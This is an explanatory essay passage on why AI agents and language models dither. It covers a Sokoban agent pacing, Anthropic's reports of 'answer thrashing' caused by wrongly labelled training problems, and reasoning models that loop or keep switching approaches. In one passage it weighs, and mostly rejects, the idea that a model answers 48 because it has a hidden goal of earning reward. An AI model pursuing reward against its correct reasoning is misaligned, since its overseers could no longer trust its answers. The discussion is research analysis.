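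This detour fits the researchers' definition of pacing because the agent returns to an earlier position without moving a box, so some of the 13,702 cycles may be dithering between equal routes. Making the agent wait would probably remove those cycles too, by giving it time to settle on one route before it sets off.

It is also unclear whether the circling has a purpose. The agent may have learned to circle when its plan is unfinished because circling gives it time. But the network has to output a move at every step, so an unfinished plan may simply produce moves that cancel out, with the extra time as a side effect. Under both explanations, cycles should come early, the plan should improve during them, and they should disappear if the agent can wait instead, so these patterns don't show which explanation is right.

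Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle. It scored 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes", and they concluded that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle. This makes a deliberate strategy less likely, though an agent could learn to circle at the right moments without representing that it is doing so. Another reader of the forum post suggested a "confusion" shard, which might be a learned tendency that takes over when no plan is ready. It would then be a competing influence with no target of its own.

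### Did training reward the pacing or only tolerate it?

The researchers argue that training would have removed the cycles if they did much harm. As evidence, they trained a feedforward network on the same game, and it almost never cycles. But cycles are much more harmful to that network. Because it has no memory, a single cycle can trap it for the rest of the level, whereas the DRC agent loses only a few steps.

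A rough calculation shows how much a circle must improve the agent's chance of success to be worthwhile. Suppose a solved level takes 30 steps, with the boxes placed at regular intervals, and a failed level runs to the 120-step limit with three boxes placed. The rewards add up to 11 for success and −9 for failure. A six-step circle reduces the total by 0.6, so it must raise a 50% chance of success to about 52%. But training discounted rewards by 3% per step, which makes delay reduce the return far more. The circle then has to raise a 50% chance to about 67%, or somewhat less if it also leads to a shorter solution.

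The average gain from six thinking steps, 4.7 percentage points, is too small to justify pacing in every level, but pacing could be worthwhile in the levels where the plan is least ready. The forum post similarly notes that the agent's hasty first pushes may be a reasonable response to the step penalty if the agent solves fewer levels but solves them faster.

Hanna and Corrado (2025) studied this question in general in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, defining a thinking action as one that earns no reward and leaves the world unchanged but alters the agent's internal state. They prove that, under a few assumptions, an optimal policy never takes a thinking action, because it could do immediately whatever it would do after thinking. Training can still favor thinking before the policy becomes optimal if the agent already acts better in the internal state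 that thinking leads to.

In one example, an agent in a ten-square corridor has two internal states. It walks away from the goal in one and toward it in the other. After one round of learning, it switches to the better state before walking. After four rounds, it switches first only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it walks without switching.

When the agent walks in a full circle in Sokoban, the board stays the same while the network's state changes, much as it would during a thinking action. Training could therefore have rewarded pacing, at least for a time. If so, pacing should fade as the network learns to act well immediately. The benefit of forced thinking did shrink on medium levels during later training, but it kept growing on hard ones. Nine layers of calculation may never be enough for hard levels. If they aren't, the best policy this network can represent may still include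 some pacing.

### Circling in a level that is already lost

Hanna and Corrado assume that the agent can always reach some reward. They note that an agent that can't reach any reward would be indifferent between thinking and acting. A Sokoban agent can end up in this position when a box gets stuck in a corner, and it might then circle until time runs out.

Once the agent has placed every box it can, each further step brings the same 0.1 penalty, so circling would be no better or worse than any other move that leaves the boxes alone. Training would give the agent little incentive to stop circling, just as it gave Leela no incentive to stop shuffling in a won ending.

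If the agent does circle in locked levels, the immediate trigger may be the lack of a complete plan, as in solvable levels. In a solvable level, the network usually forms a plan and stops circling, but a locked level has no plan to find. A short clip of the circling would look the same in either case, but an ordinary search program can check whether the level is still solvable when the circling starts. Extra thinking steps should shorten the circling only if the level is still solvable.

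Taufeeque and colleagues found one endless loop of a rare kind, in which the agent alternates between rival options. In one training level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for a second box, then removes the second to put the first one back, and repeats this indefinitely. Each exchange adds 1 to the agent's reward and subtracts 1, and every step carries a penalty. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planner that handles its goals one at a time undoes the first to achieve the second.

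Switching between boxes isn't always a fault. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first because this saves walking. The path-channel study doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch.

### Agents that can wait, and agents that can't remember

The Sokoban agent has to move to gain time to think. If it had a wait action with the same penalty as a step, waiting would work at least as well and be more flexible, because an agent moving on a grid can return to its starting square only after an even number of moves. Circling is therefore weaker evidence that an agent needs time if the agent can also wait. Such an agent might also do its extra thinking while standing still, and an observer counting circles would miss it. A language model can similarly write out more reasoning before it answers.

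Waiting does little harm in Sokoban because nothing else moves. Hanna and Corrado make the same assumption in their model and point out that this assumption fails in driving, where traffic keeps moving while the driver thinks.

Pacing or waiting doesn't help an agent think if it has no memory. The feedforward Sokoban network also forms plans, but it computes them from scratch at every step, and they don't improve over time. The cheese agent has no memory either, so if it hovers at a fork, it can't be gaining time to decide.

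## A language model that works out one answer and writes another

The Sokoban agent mostly stopped circling once its plan was ready, but a language model can work out an answer and still go back and forth. In February 2026, Anthropic described a behavior it calls "answer thrashing" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports its tests of the model. In some training transcripts, the model worked out one answer to a problem, wrote down another, noticed the mistake and then made it again. Anthropic had seen the same behavior in an earlier model, Opus 4.5.

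A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the text so far, including what it has just written. Models like Opus 4.6 write out their reasoning before they answer, so a transcript shows each change of answer in order.

### The triangle

In the card's example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. Its algebra reaches −½S = −12, where S is the area. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model first writes 48, then does the multiplication and gets 24, but still gives 48 as its final answer.

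The model then alternates between 24 and 48. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident", apologizes, gives 48 again, corrects itself in capital letters and blames the errors on a demon. Near the end it works through the algebra again and correctly reaches 24, but on the next line it gives the area as 48.

The model dithers between answers rather than places, and its switches follow a pattern. In the excerpts Anthropic published, it writes 24 right after writing out the multiplication or catching a slip, and 48 mostly where it states a result. After writing 24, it goes on to state the final answer, which leads it to write 48, and seeing 48 prompts another correction. The hungry and thirsty animal was stuck in a similar way.

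Earlier slips in the transcript don't prevent the next one and may make it more likely. Language models tend to continue patterns in their own text, so each statement that the answer is 48 could raise the probability of another. The Dark-Room agent may have kept looping for the same reason. A researcher could test this by deleting the earlier slips from the transcript and checking whether 48 becomes less likely at the same point.

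### How a wrong label could teach the wrong answer

Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with an incorrect label. Training rewards attempts that match the label, which is the stored answer to the problem. For the triangle problem, the correct answer is 24, but training gave the model more reward for answering 48. According to Anthropic, this seems to have created a conflict between an answer the model had internalized and its correct reasoning at the time.

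Anthropic doesn't describe the intermediate steps, but they follow from how this kind of training usually works. Suppose the model attempts the problem 100 times. It answers 24 in 98 attempts and, because of slips in its working, 48 in the other two. Since the problem is wrongly labelled 48, those two attempts earn reward and the 98 correct ones earn nothing. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the two rewarded attempts. In the next round it answers 48 more often, so that answer is rewarded more often and becomes more likely still.

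The model could get better at answering 48 by becoming worse at algebra or by learning to recognize this problem and memorizing its answer. Training should favor memorizing, because bad algebra would lose reward on the many problems with correct labels, while recognizing one triangle loses nothing elsewhere. The model ends up still doing the arithmetic correctly but with a memorized answer that contradicts it.

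Training would also do little to stop the thrashing itself. The example ends with 48, the answer that earned reward. If only the final answer counted, a transcript full of reversals would score as well as one that went straight to 48. Taufeeque and colleagues argued that training doesn't remove the Sokoban agent's circling because it reduces reward only slightly, and the reversals here might not reduce reward at all.

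The model may have learned the answer 48 before it was rewarded for it. Wrong labels often come from published solutions that contain mistakes, and the same solution may have been in the model's earlier training data. Reward would then have strengthened an association the model already had. The transcript would look the same either way, but testing versions of the model saved before it trained on the problem could show when the preference for 48 appeared.

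The size of the effect is also unclear, because Anthropic gives no figure for "often" or for the share of labels that were wrong. If 1% of the labels were wrong and half of all thrashing occurred on those problems, thrashing would be about 99 times as likely on a problem with a wrong label, which would be strong evidence. If a third of the labels were wrong and half of all thrashing still occurred on those problems, it would be only twice as likely.

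### Tracing the 48 inside the network

Anthropic's researchers used two tools to look for the memorized answer inside the network. One was an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to a particular output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can connect with a recognizable meaning or effect. The team traced the model's answer of 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem.

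The feature was active before the model had written any reasoning, so a slip in the written algebra can't have first activated it. This fits memorization well but doesn't prove it, because a network can also form a quick, wrong guess while it reads.

An attribution graph has other limits. Researchers usually compute it on a simplified stand-in for the network, and it explains one output in one text, often incompletely. It also can't show how a feature arose. To confirm that this feature causes the error, researchers could suppress it and see whether the model writes 24 and stops, much like subtracting the cheese vector from the maze agent's activations. Anthropic's account doesn't include such an experiment.

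The other tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. Given the activity at one token of the problem statement, it produced explanations about recognizing a classic geometry problem, with wording like "the standard answer is 48". These explanations are easier to read than a graph, and they also connect the number with recognizing the problem.

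The oracle is also easier to overinterpret, because it is a language model and can produce a plausible story that goes beyond the activity it received. Researchers often build oracles from a copy of the model they want to study. If they did so here, the copy might have memorized the same wrong answer and recalled it after recognizing the triangle. Even an accurate description shows only that information is present at that token, not that the model uses it later. The graph is better evidence of later use, so the two tools are more convincing together than alone.

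Neither tool identifies the wrong label as the cause. That part of the explanation relies on Anthropic's training records, which show what the label was.

Changing the numbers in the problem would be a simple further check. Suppose the new correct answer is 30. If the model alternates between 30 and 48, it has memorized an answer to this kind of problem. If it alternates between 30 and 60, it tends to double the correct answer, and memorization explains little of the behavior. If it writes 30 and stops, the memorized answer was probably tied to the exact original wording.

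### Numbers and variable names

In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again reports thrashing on specific answers, often numbers but also variable names in code. It describes the model as intending to say one word, producing another, and then repeatedly failing to correct itself. Anthropic revises its earlier explanation, concluding that wrong labels are not always the cause and that memorized sequences in general may cause thrashing.

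A variable is a named place to store a value in a program, and the programmer can choose almost any name. Suppose a program calls its list of customers `client_rows`, while thousands of programs in the training data use `client_list` in the same position. A model extending the program has to copy the unusual name, but the familiar one may be more probable when it reaches that point. Repetition in the training data can cause this even if no one marked `client_list` as a correct answer.

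This weakens the wrong-label account as a general explanation of thrashing, but not much as an explanation of the triangle case, where Anthropic knows the label was wrong and found 48 active before the reasoning started. Wrong labels and frequent repetition can both make a model memorize a sequence that the current text contradicts. If the broader explanation is right, correcting every label would make thrashing rarer without eliminating it.

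Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was about 70% less common during Mythos Preview's training than during Opus 4.6's. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was around 0.03%. The card doesn't explain the decline. Possible causes include better labels, less repetition of the same material, and a model that recovers from its slips before they become a loop.

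In most transcripts with thrashing, Mythos Preview recovers and either completes the task or gives the right answer in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it gives up on overcoming the wrong answer and returns an empty result, such as an empty list. An observer who checked only final answers would miss the recoveries and have trouble telling the empty results from ordinary failures.

### Two goals, or two routes to an answer?

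In the triangle transcript, the model gets 24 every time it checks its work. Nowhere in the published excerpts does it argue that 48 is correct, look for a way to justify it or give a reason to prefer it. It eventually writes that it will accept 48, but only so that it can move on. The excerpts therefore don't support reading the transcript as a struggle between a part of the model that favors 24 and a part that favors 48.

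A better comparison is the Stroop test, in which people see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink's color. Reading is so automatic that they answer more slowly and sometimes say "red". They have two routes to a spoken word, and the faster one gives the wrong result, even though they have no goal of saying "red". In the triangle problem, one route leads from recognizing the problem to 48, and the other leads through the algebra to 24.

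A hidden goal of earning reward could explain why the model answers 48, but it doesn't easily explain the rest of its behavior. Training rewarded 48, so a model that had learned to pursue reward might give that answer even while its reasoning favored 24. The written reasoning doesn't mention reward, but it isn't a complete record of what the network computes, so this remains possible. However, such a model would have no obvious reason to keep trying to write 24. It should also use the right variable names, since wrong ones usually break a program.

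Researchers could test what the model has learned by changing the form of the answer. They could ask for the area in square millimeters, where the two answers become 2,400 and 4,800, or ask only whether it is more than 30 square centimeters. If the model has only memorized the digits "48", it should then answer correctly. If its answers still fit an area of 48 square centimeters, it has learned something more general, which could be a false belief about this triangle or a goal of getting 48 accepted. Only a goal would lead the model to take further steps, such as altering its algebra to get 48.

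None of the three main explanations of dithering fits this case without adjustment. The correct working is in front of the model, so it isn't missing a memory or misreading the problem. Control failure, meaning a lapse with no rival, isn't enough either, because the memorized answer is a rival and removing it should end the thrashing. The case is therefore a form of competing influences, but they compete over what to write next, whereas the cheese and the corner in the maze are different places to end up.

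A value tie is hard to rule out. The model consistently treats 24 as correct, so its judgment of the answers isn't tied, but its next-token probabilities might be. If 48 and 24 were equally likely each time it stated a result, it would produce a run of five 48s about 3% of the time. If 48 had a probability of 0.9, it would do so 59% of the time. Such a run would normally favor the second possibility, but Anthropic chose this transcript because it was striking, which makes a rare run of luck more likely to appear. Anyone with access to the model could settle the matter by reading the probabilities directly.

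Forcing the model to stop at its first calculated result, 24, would give the correct area, so its later reversals don't improve the answer. But stopping there would have scored worse on the faulty measure used to train it.

### A failure on familiar ground

Most of the wavering agents so far were in situations unlike their training. The triangle problem caused trouble because it was familiar, and the model's memorized answer interfered with the algebra.

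In CoinRun, one would expect a conflict only after the coin moved. In the triangle problem, the conflict existed during training because the reward for that problem favored an answer inconsistent with the rest of the model's mathematical training. A distribution shift might help here, since different numbers or wording could leave the memorized answer inactive.

Anthropic did not observe this kind of distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. The Mythos Preview card includes a similar forecast. This seems reasonable for conflicts caused by wrong labels, which are specific to particular training problems. It is less certain for those caused by memorized sequences, because users write code with unusual variable names and change the numbers in famous puzzles. The model may simply get those cases wrong, or get them right after one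 correction, but a memorized answer could still conflict with the one it works out.

### Signs of frustration

The transcripts are full of exasperated language, and Anthropic checked whether anything inside the models corresponded to it. Anthropic examined Opus 4.6 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error was also active in many cases, and one for frustration was active in some.

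These features also activate without thrashing. Anthropic estimates that the panic feature was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, perhaps 15 times the share that contained thrashing, and it was often active in long reasoning that expressed no distress. The frustration feature was also active when the model had no second answer but was stuck on an integral, because each method led back to the statement that the integral equals itself.

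For Mythos Preview, the researchers averaged the internal representations of emotion concepts over 40 examples of thrashing. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern. The timing suggests the network detects that something is wrong around the time of the first wrong answer. The average doesn't show how many of the 40 examples had these changes, or whether the emotion-related activity keeps the thrashing going. Some of the activity may reflect the angry words in the text. Anthropic reports evidence in its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 that such representations influence behavior, but cautions that they respond to surface meaning and context.

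Anthropic treats thrashing as a possible welfare concern, in case models can have good or bad experiences. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6, the model suggested that thrashing was an unusually plausible source of negative experience, if it has experiences at all, because something overrides a conclusion it has correctly reached. Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's perspective. Some of the interviewed instances had also seen drafts of the system card, so the model may have been interpreting Anthropic's description rather than reporting on its own states. Its remarks therefore don't help much in working out what causes thrashing.

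### Later models and a different kind of reversal

Later cards sort the training transcripts into broader categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, distinguishes general frustration, sustained uncertainty and frustrated outbursts. Mythos 5 was more prone to outbursts than Opus 4.8 but did not show elevated uncertainty. Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause of these behaviors. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that distress was slightly less frequent during this stage of training than in other recent models.

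A thrashing transcript could fall into any of these categories, so their rates don't measure how often thrashing occurs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) counts a transcript as sustained uncertainty if the model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. The share of such transcripts reached more than 10% early in the training of Opus 4.8 and never exceeded 4% for Opus 5. Even 4% is about 400 times the estimated rate of answer thrashing, so most of these transcripts probably involve something other than thrashing.

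In the card's example, Opus 5 was solving a probability problem with two defensible readings, one giving 1/3 and the other 2/5. It changed its mind 30 times before choosing, and at one point put the odds between them at "50-50". It had arguments for both answers and no clear way to rank them, so the cause was much closer to a value tie than in the triangle example.

The two transcripts show the same alternation and the same outbursts, but different remedies should work for each. Rewording the probability problem so that it has only one reading should stop Opus 5 from switching. Clarifying the triangle problem wouldn't help Opus 4.6, which could already derive 24, unless the new wording also kept it from recognizing the problem.

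## Reasoning models that loop or keep changing their approach

Opus 4.6's thrashing depended on a memorized answer, but a language model can also get stuck on a problem it has never seen. It may restate the same fact, restart the same failed argument, or drop one method after another without finishing any.

Researchers can see a reasoning model loop or change its approach in the text it writes before answering. That text also serves as the model's memory, so a failed attempt remains there and can affect the next one.

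### Temperature

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. A token with score *z* has a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose the model writes "so" with probability 0.6 and "wait" with probability 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and at 0.2 they become 0.88 and 0.12. The model samples at any temperature above zero, but at zero it always writes "so", which is called greedy choice.

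In practice, greedy choice makes language models loop, as it does memoryless maze agents. A greedy maze agent without memory is trapped once it returns to an earlier square, because it makes the same choices again. That proof doesn't apply to a language model, because its text grows with every token and it never returns to exactly the same situation.

### Two attempts that went in circles

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open models on problems from the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. They examined two attempts by OpenThinker3-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using greedy decoding.

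In one problem, the letters A to L are randomly split into six pairs, and each pair's letters are written in alphabetical order to form a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept rederiving the fact that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. It broke off, restated the question several times, began to consider the pairs containing G, and went back to the order of the letters. Its wording varied less and less until it was repeating the same sentences. It never reached the useful observation that, for the last word to contain G, no pair can consist of two letters from H to L.

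The other problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly found that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in even positions. After setting the last digit aside, it still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit zero. Several times, it detected the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake.

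OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained by distillation, meaning that it (the student) learned from reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B (the teacher). Pipis and colleagues cut off the letter-pairing attempt where its final loop began and had both models continue it greedily, five times each. The student looped every time. The teacher produced two different continuations across its five runs, neither of which looped. One reached the correct answer and the other missed a case.

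They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 found key insights in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 32 and 8. The student therefore looped because it was so unlikely to take the next useful step, not because the text so far made a loop inevitable.

### Which models loop

Pipis and colleagues counted an attempt as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times, so their count includes only loops that end in verbatim repetition. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) defined looping more broadly, as repeatedly returning to a line of reasoning that the model had already found to be wrong. They looked only at failed attempts, so the columns below are not directly comparable. All the models belong to one family distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

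| Parameters | All attempts, greedy (Pipis and colleagues) | Failed attempts, greedy (Wolf and colleagues) | Failed attempts, sampling (Wolf and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 76% | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 49% | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | – | 44% | 28% |
| 32 billion | 37% | – | – |

Larger models loop less, and sampling reduces looping at every size where Wolf and colleagues compared results with and without it. These figures don't show how many failures the loops caused, since a model that can't solve a problem may fail whether or not it loops.

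Students also loop more than their teachers. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of attempts and OpenThinker3-7B in 10%, compared with 4% for their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more often than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning. Looping was more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easier problems, often because they found the answer and then kept announcing that they were about to give it.

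*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between model size and looping. It used 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles, and counted repeated digits separately from repeated statements. Its figures for statements are closer to the other two studies' results than its conclusion suggests. As the distilled DeepSeek models grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, the share of problems with statement loops fell from 45% to 37% to 36%. In the Qwen3 family, it was 10%, 5% and 4% at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Digit loops didn't fall in the same way, and the differences between families were large. One 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on statements in only 6% of problems, so training can matter more than size. None of the open models without reasoning training exceeded 3%.

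Duan and colleagues also found that a model starts going over the same ideas before it repeats the same words. They trained a detector on the models' internal activity to predict loops. It caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically about 45 sentences before the text began to repeat. But it also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of normal attempts, so stopping at every warning would cut off many of them.

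### A hard step forward and an easy step back

Pipis and colleagues trained small language models on an artificial task to study how imperfect learning causes loops. In the task, a starting point leads to a junction where five paths separate, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model's input is a list of all the connections, with random labels. The model learns from example walks that move one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

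A perfect student choosing greedily would always go forward. Only the junction is hard, because everywhere else there is just one way forward. There, the student has to work out which of five paths leads to the goal, and training often fails to teach it this. A student that can't tell the paths apart splits the 0.7 probability of going forward evenly among them, giving each 0.14. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3, which is now the largest. The greedy student therefore goes back to the start, returns to the junction, and goes back again.

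In general, if the examples go back with probability *p* and the student can't tell *n* paths apart, going back becomes the most likely choice whenever

*p* > (1 − *p*)/*n*.

With *p* at 0.3, three paths are enough.

The trained model behaved much like this, even though it could see its earlier moves. When it chose greedily, it reached the goal in 5.5% of walks, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened the paths, the model learned to choose correctly at the junction and the looping almost disappeared.

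This can explain the letter-pairing attempt. The model can always restate how the words are formed, and that step is easy to learn from the teacher's text, while the next useful idea is different in every problem. Uncertainty about how to go forward is enough to keep the model returning to the restatement, even without a competing goal.

### Making the same mistake again

In a second version of the task, each example walk follows one of the five paths, chosen at random, to the end and returns to the start if it was the wrong one. All five choices are equally good, so this is a value tie. The student's learned probabilities were off by about 0.05 from the correct value of 0.2. When the student chooses greedily, those errors determine which path it takes.

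The student's favorite path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. If its errors had changed from one visit to the next, it would still have tried different paths. On average it took its most-used path almost 12 times per walk, and it reached the goal in only 44% of walks.

The student's bias must be partly in what it learned, because copying its last choice can't fully explain it. Its second favorite also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and greedy choice never takes the second favorite, so the student had no such choice to copy. This resembles the divisibility problem, in which the model restarted and made the same mistake each time.

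Pipis and colleagues then changed the example walks so that the probability of choosing each path already tried fell by 0.1 on later visits. A student trained on these walks never repeated a path when choosing greedily, and it always reached the goal. Like the maze agents that copied explorers, it had learned to use its record of what it had already tried.

Repetition can also make further repetition more likely. The researchers returned to the first version of the task and made one in every 1,000 examples a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. These examples were too rare to noticeably change the student's early choices, but once the student began to loop, its probability of going back rose toward 1. Ordinary training text also contains some repetitive passages, which may be why circular reasoning can end in the same sentence over and over.

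### Why a higher temperature treats the symptom

Raising the temperature lets the student occasionally take a path to which it assigns a probability of 0.14, but doesn't teach it which path is right. Pipis and colleagues tested this in a variant of the first task in which the example walks sometimes explored wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the student's walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The student reached the goal within the step limit 72% of the time, compared with almost always for a perfect learner.

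With five equally good paths, sampling let the student reach the goal about 99% of the time, in walks as long as its teacher's. Raising the temperature therefore works well when a loop comes from small errors in choosing between equally good options, but poorly when the model hasn't learned the step it needs. The OpenThinker3 models seem to have some of the second problem, since at high temperatures they rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

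Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 because lower settings may cause looping, particularly on complex mathematics. According to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's blog, the setting has no effect on two later Google models.

### Dropping an approach too soon

A model can also waver without repeating itself, by starting an algebraic solution, switching to geometry, trying a numerical search and finishing none of them. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "underthinking". In one response, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 approaches. The researchers judged that the first could have led to the answer, but the model dropped it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and ended with a guess.

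On average, wrong responses contained more than five times as many changes of approach as correct ones. A hard problem can lead to both switching and mistakes, so this difference doesn't show that switching causes mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore had two other models judge whether each abandoned approach could have worked. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one abandoned approach that the judges considered sound.

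That figure is weak evidence because the judges could see the correct answer, and in a check they approved 18% of approaches that had led to a wrong answer. If their errors were independent, a response with six hopeless approaches would have a 70% chance of getting at least one approved.

The remedy the researchers tried provides better evidence. During the first 600 tokens of each approach, they subtracted 3 from the scores of words such as "alternatively". At a temperature of 1, this divides the odds of such a word by about 20. The penalty favors continuing the current approach, like the margin that keeps a hungry and thirsty animal eating.

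| Model and test | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words | Switching words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, graduate-level science | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
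| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five cases, as expected if some of the switching was dithering. But it rose most in the case where the penalty removed the fewest switching words. The penalty removed more than half of DeepSeek-R1's switching words and raised its accuracy by one percentage point, so most of its switches apparently had little effect either way. Simply asking DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4%.

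*SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that approaches shorter than 100 tokens are more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. The paper doesn't treat switching itself as the fault, since a model needs to leave an approach that can't work.

### Changing a right answer to a wrong one

Some models find the right answer, then change it to a wrong one as they keep reasoning. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) stopped two models after different amounts of reasoning, from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and compared the answers. If a model was about to finish early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to keep it going. On one counting problem, a distilled DeepSeek model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had changed its answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have overcounted.

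The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried a second valid method and made a slip. In the other 10, its text had deteriorated.

Zhou and colleagues give convincing individual cases of harmful changes, but their accuracy figures don't support their claim that these outnumber helpful changes beyond about 7,000 tokens. The distilled DeepSeek model got 53.8% of the 60 AIME problems right at 8,000 tokens and 54.9% at 16,000, which couldn't happen if more answers had become wrong than right in between. Accuracy did peak at 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, but the later fall is equivalent to only about half a problem.

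*Does Thinking More Always Help?* describes a similar rise and fall in accuracy across several models and benchmarks. A fall in accuracy is not enough to show that a model is wavering, because longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy for other reasons. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Benton, Perez and aryopg (2025) built tasks on which Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information the longer they reasoned.

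### When reconsidering helps

Prompting a model to reconsider can correct many more answers than it spoils. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), models answered mathematics problems twice, the second time with a cue to reconsider. The second attempt corrected 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500. Another try with the same skill would have corrected about as many as it spoiled, which is nearly what happened on crosswords (5,380 and 5,004). Models rarely changed course without a prompt, and doing so didn't reliably help, even when they were uncertain.

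*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, across eight models, final accuracy depended mostly on the first answer a model reached. After that answer, the models did more checking on easy problems than on hard ones. Wang and colleagues found that models change approach more on hard problems. The two findings are compatible because many of those changes come before the first answer.

Wolf and colleagues analyze mathematically when reconsidering is worthwhile. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one of the roughly one million possible sequences is correct. A model that learns only that its last sequence failed can rule out only that sequence, but if it learns that its first step was wrong, it can rule out half of them.

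They prove that if a model identifies its earliest mistake often enough, and doesn't resume from a step it has ruled out, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. If it can find mistakes only in the second half of the solution until it has eliminated all of them, its chance of choosing the right first step doesn't improve for a very long time, which for a 20-step solution means at least the first 1,023 failed attempts. A looping model violates the condition that it not resume from a step it has ruled out.

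Wolf and colleagues also measured how much reconsidering helped in real attempts. They cut off a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning at many points and sampled 100 final answers from each point. The share of correct answers generally rose during successful attempts, with some reversals, but stayed low and fluctuated during failed ones. Most self-corrections in the successful attempts changed the share very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. How often a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor measure of whether its reconsidering is useful.

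### Training a model to stop at the right time

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), an early account of the opposite problem, describes models that reason far too much about simple questions. It reports that models trained on their own responses to reason less performed about as well. But training only for brevity may also discourage useful corrections.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more selective method. GRPO, a common way of training reasoning models, gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on the final answer. If a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, GRPO discourages the reasoning that found the answer along with the reasoning that lost it. Lee and colleagues instead divide each attempt at the points where the model commits to an answer. They reward the text leading to a correct answer and penalize the text leading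 to a wrong one. They give less credit each time the model confirms the same correct answer again.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 57.0% with GRPO, 58.1% with an improved version of it, and 59.5% when they added their method to the improved version. GRPO with a simple bonus for short correct responses gave 56.9%. Compared with the improved version alone, their method reduced abandoned approaches by 41% without shortening responses. The model also pointed out contradictions in its own reasoning 13% more often, so it was still checking its work.

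The results don't fully match the explanation, however. The model changed right answers to wrong ones most often on AIME 2025, so the method should have helped most there. Adding the method to the improved version of GRPO lowered accuracy on that test from 50.3% to 47.5%.

### Frontier models

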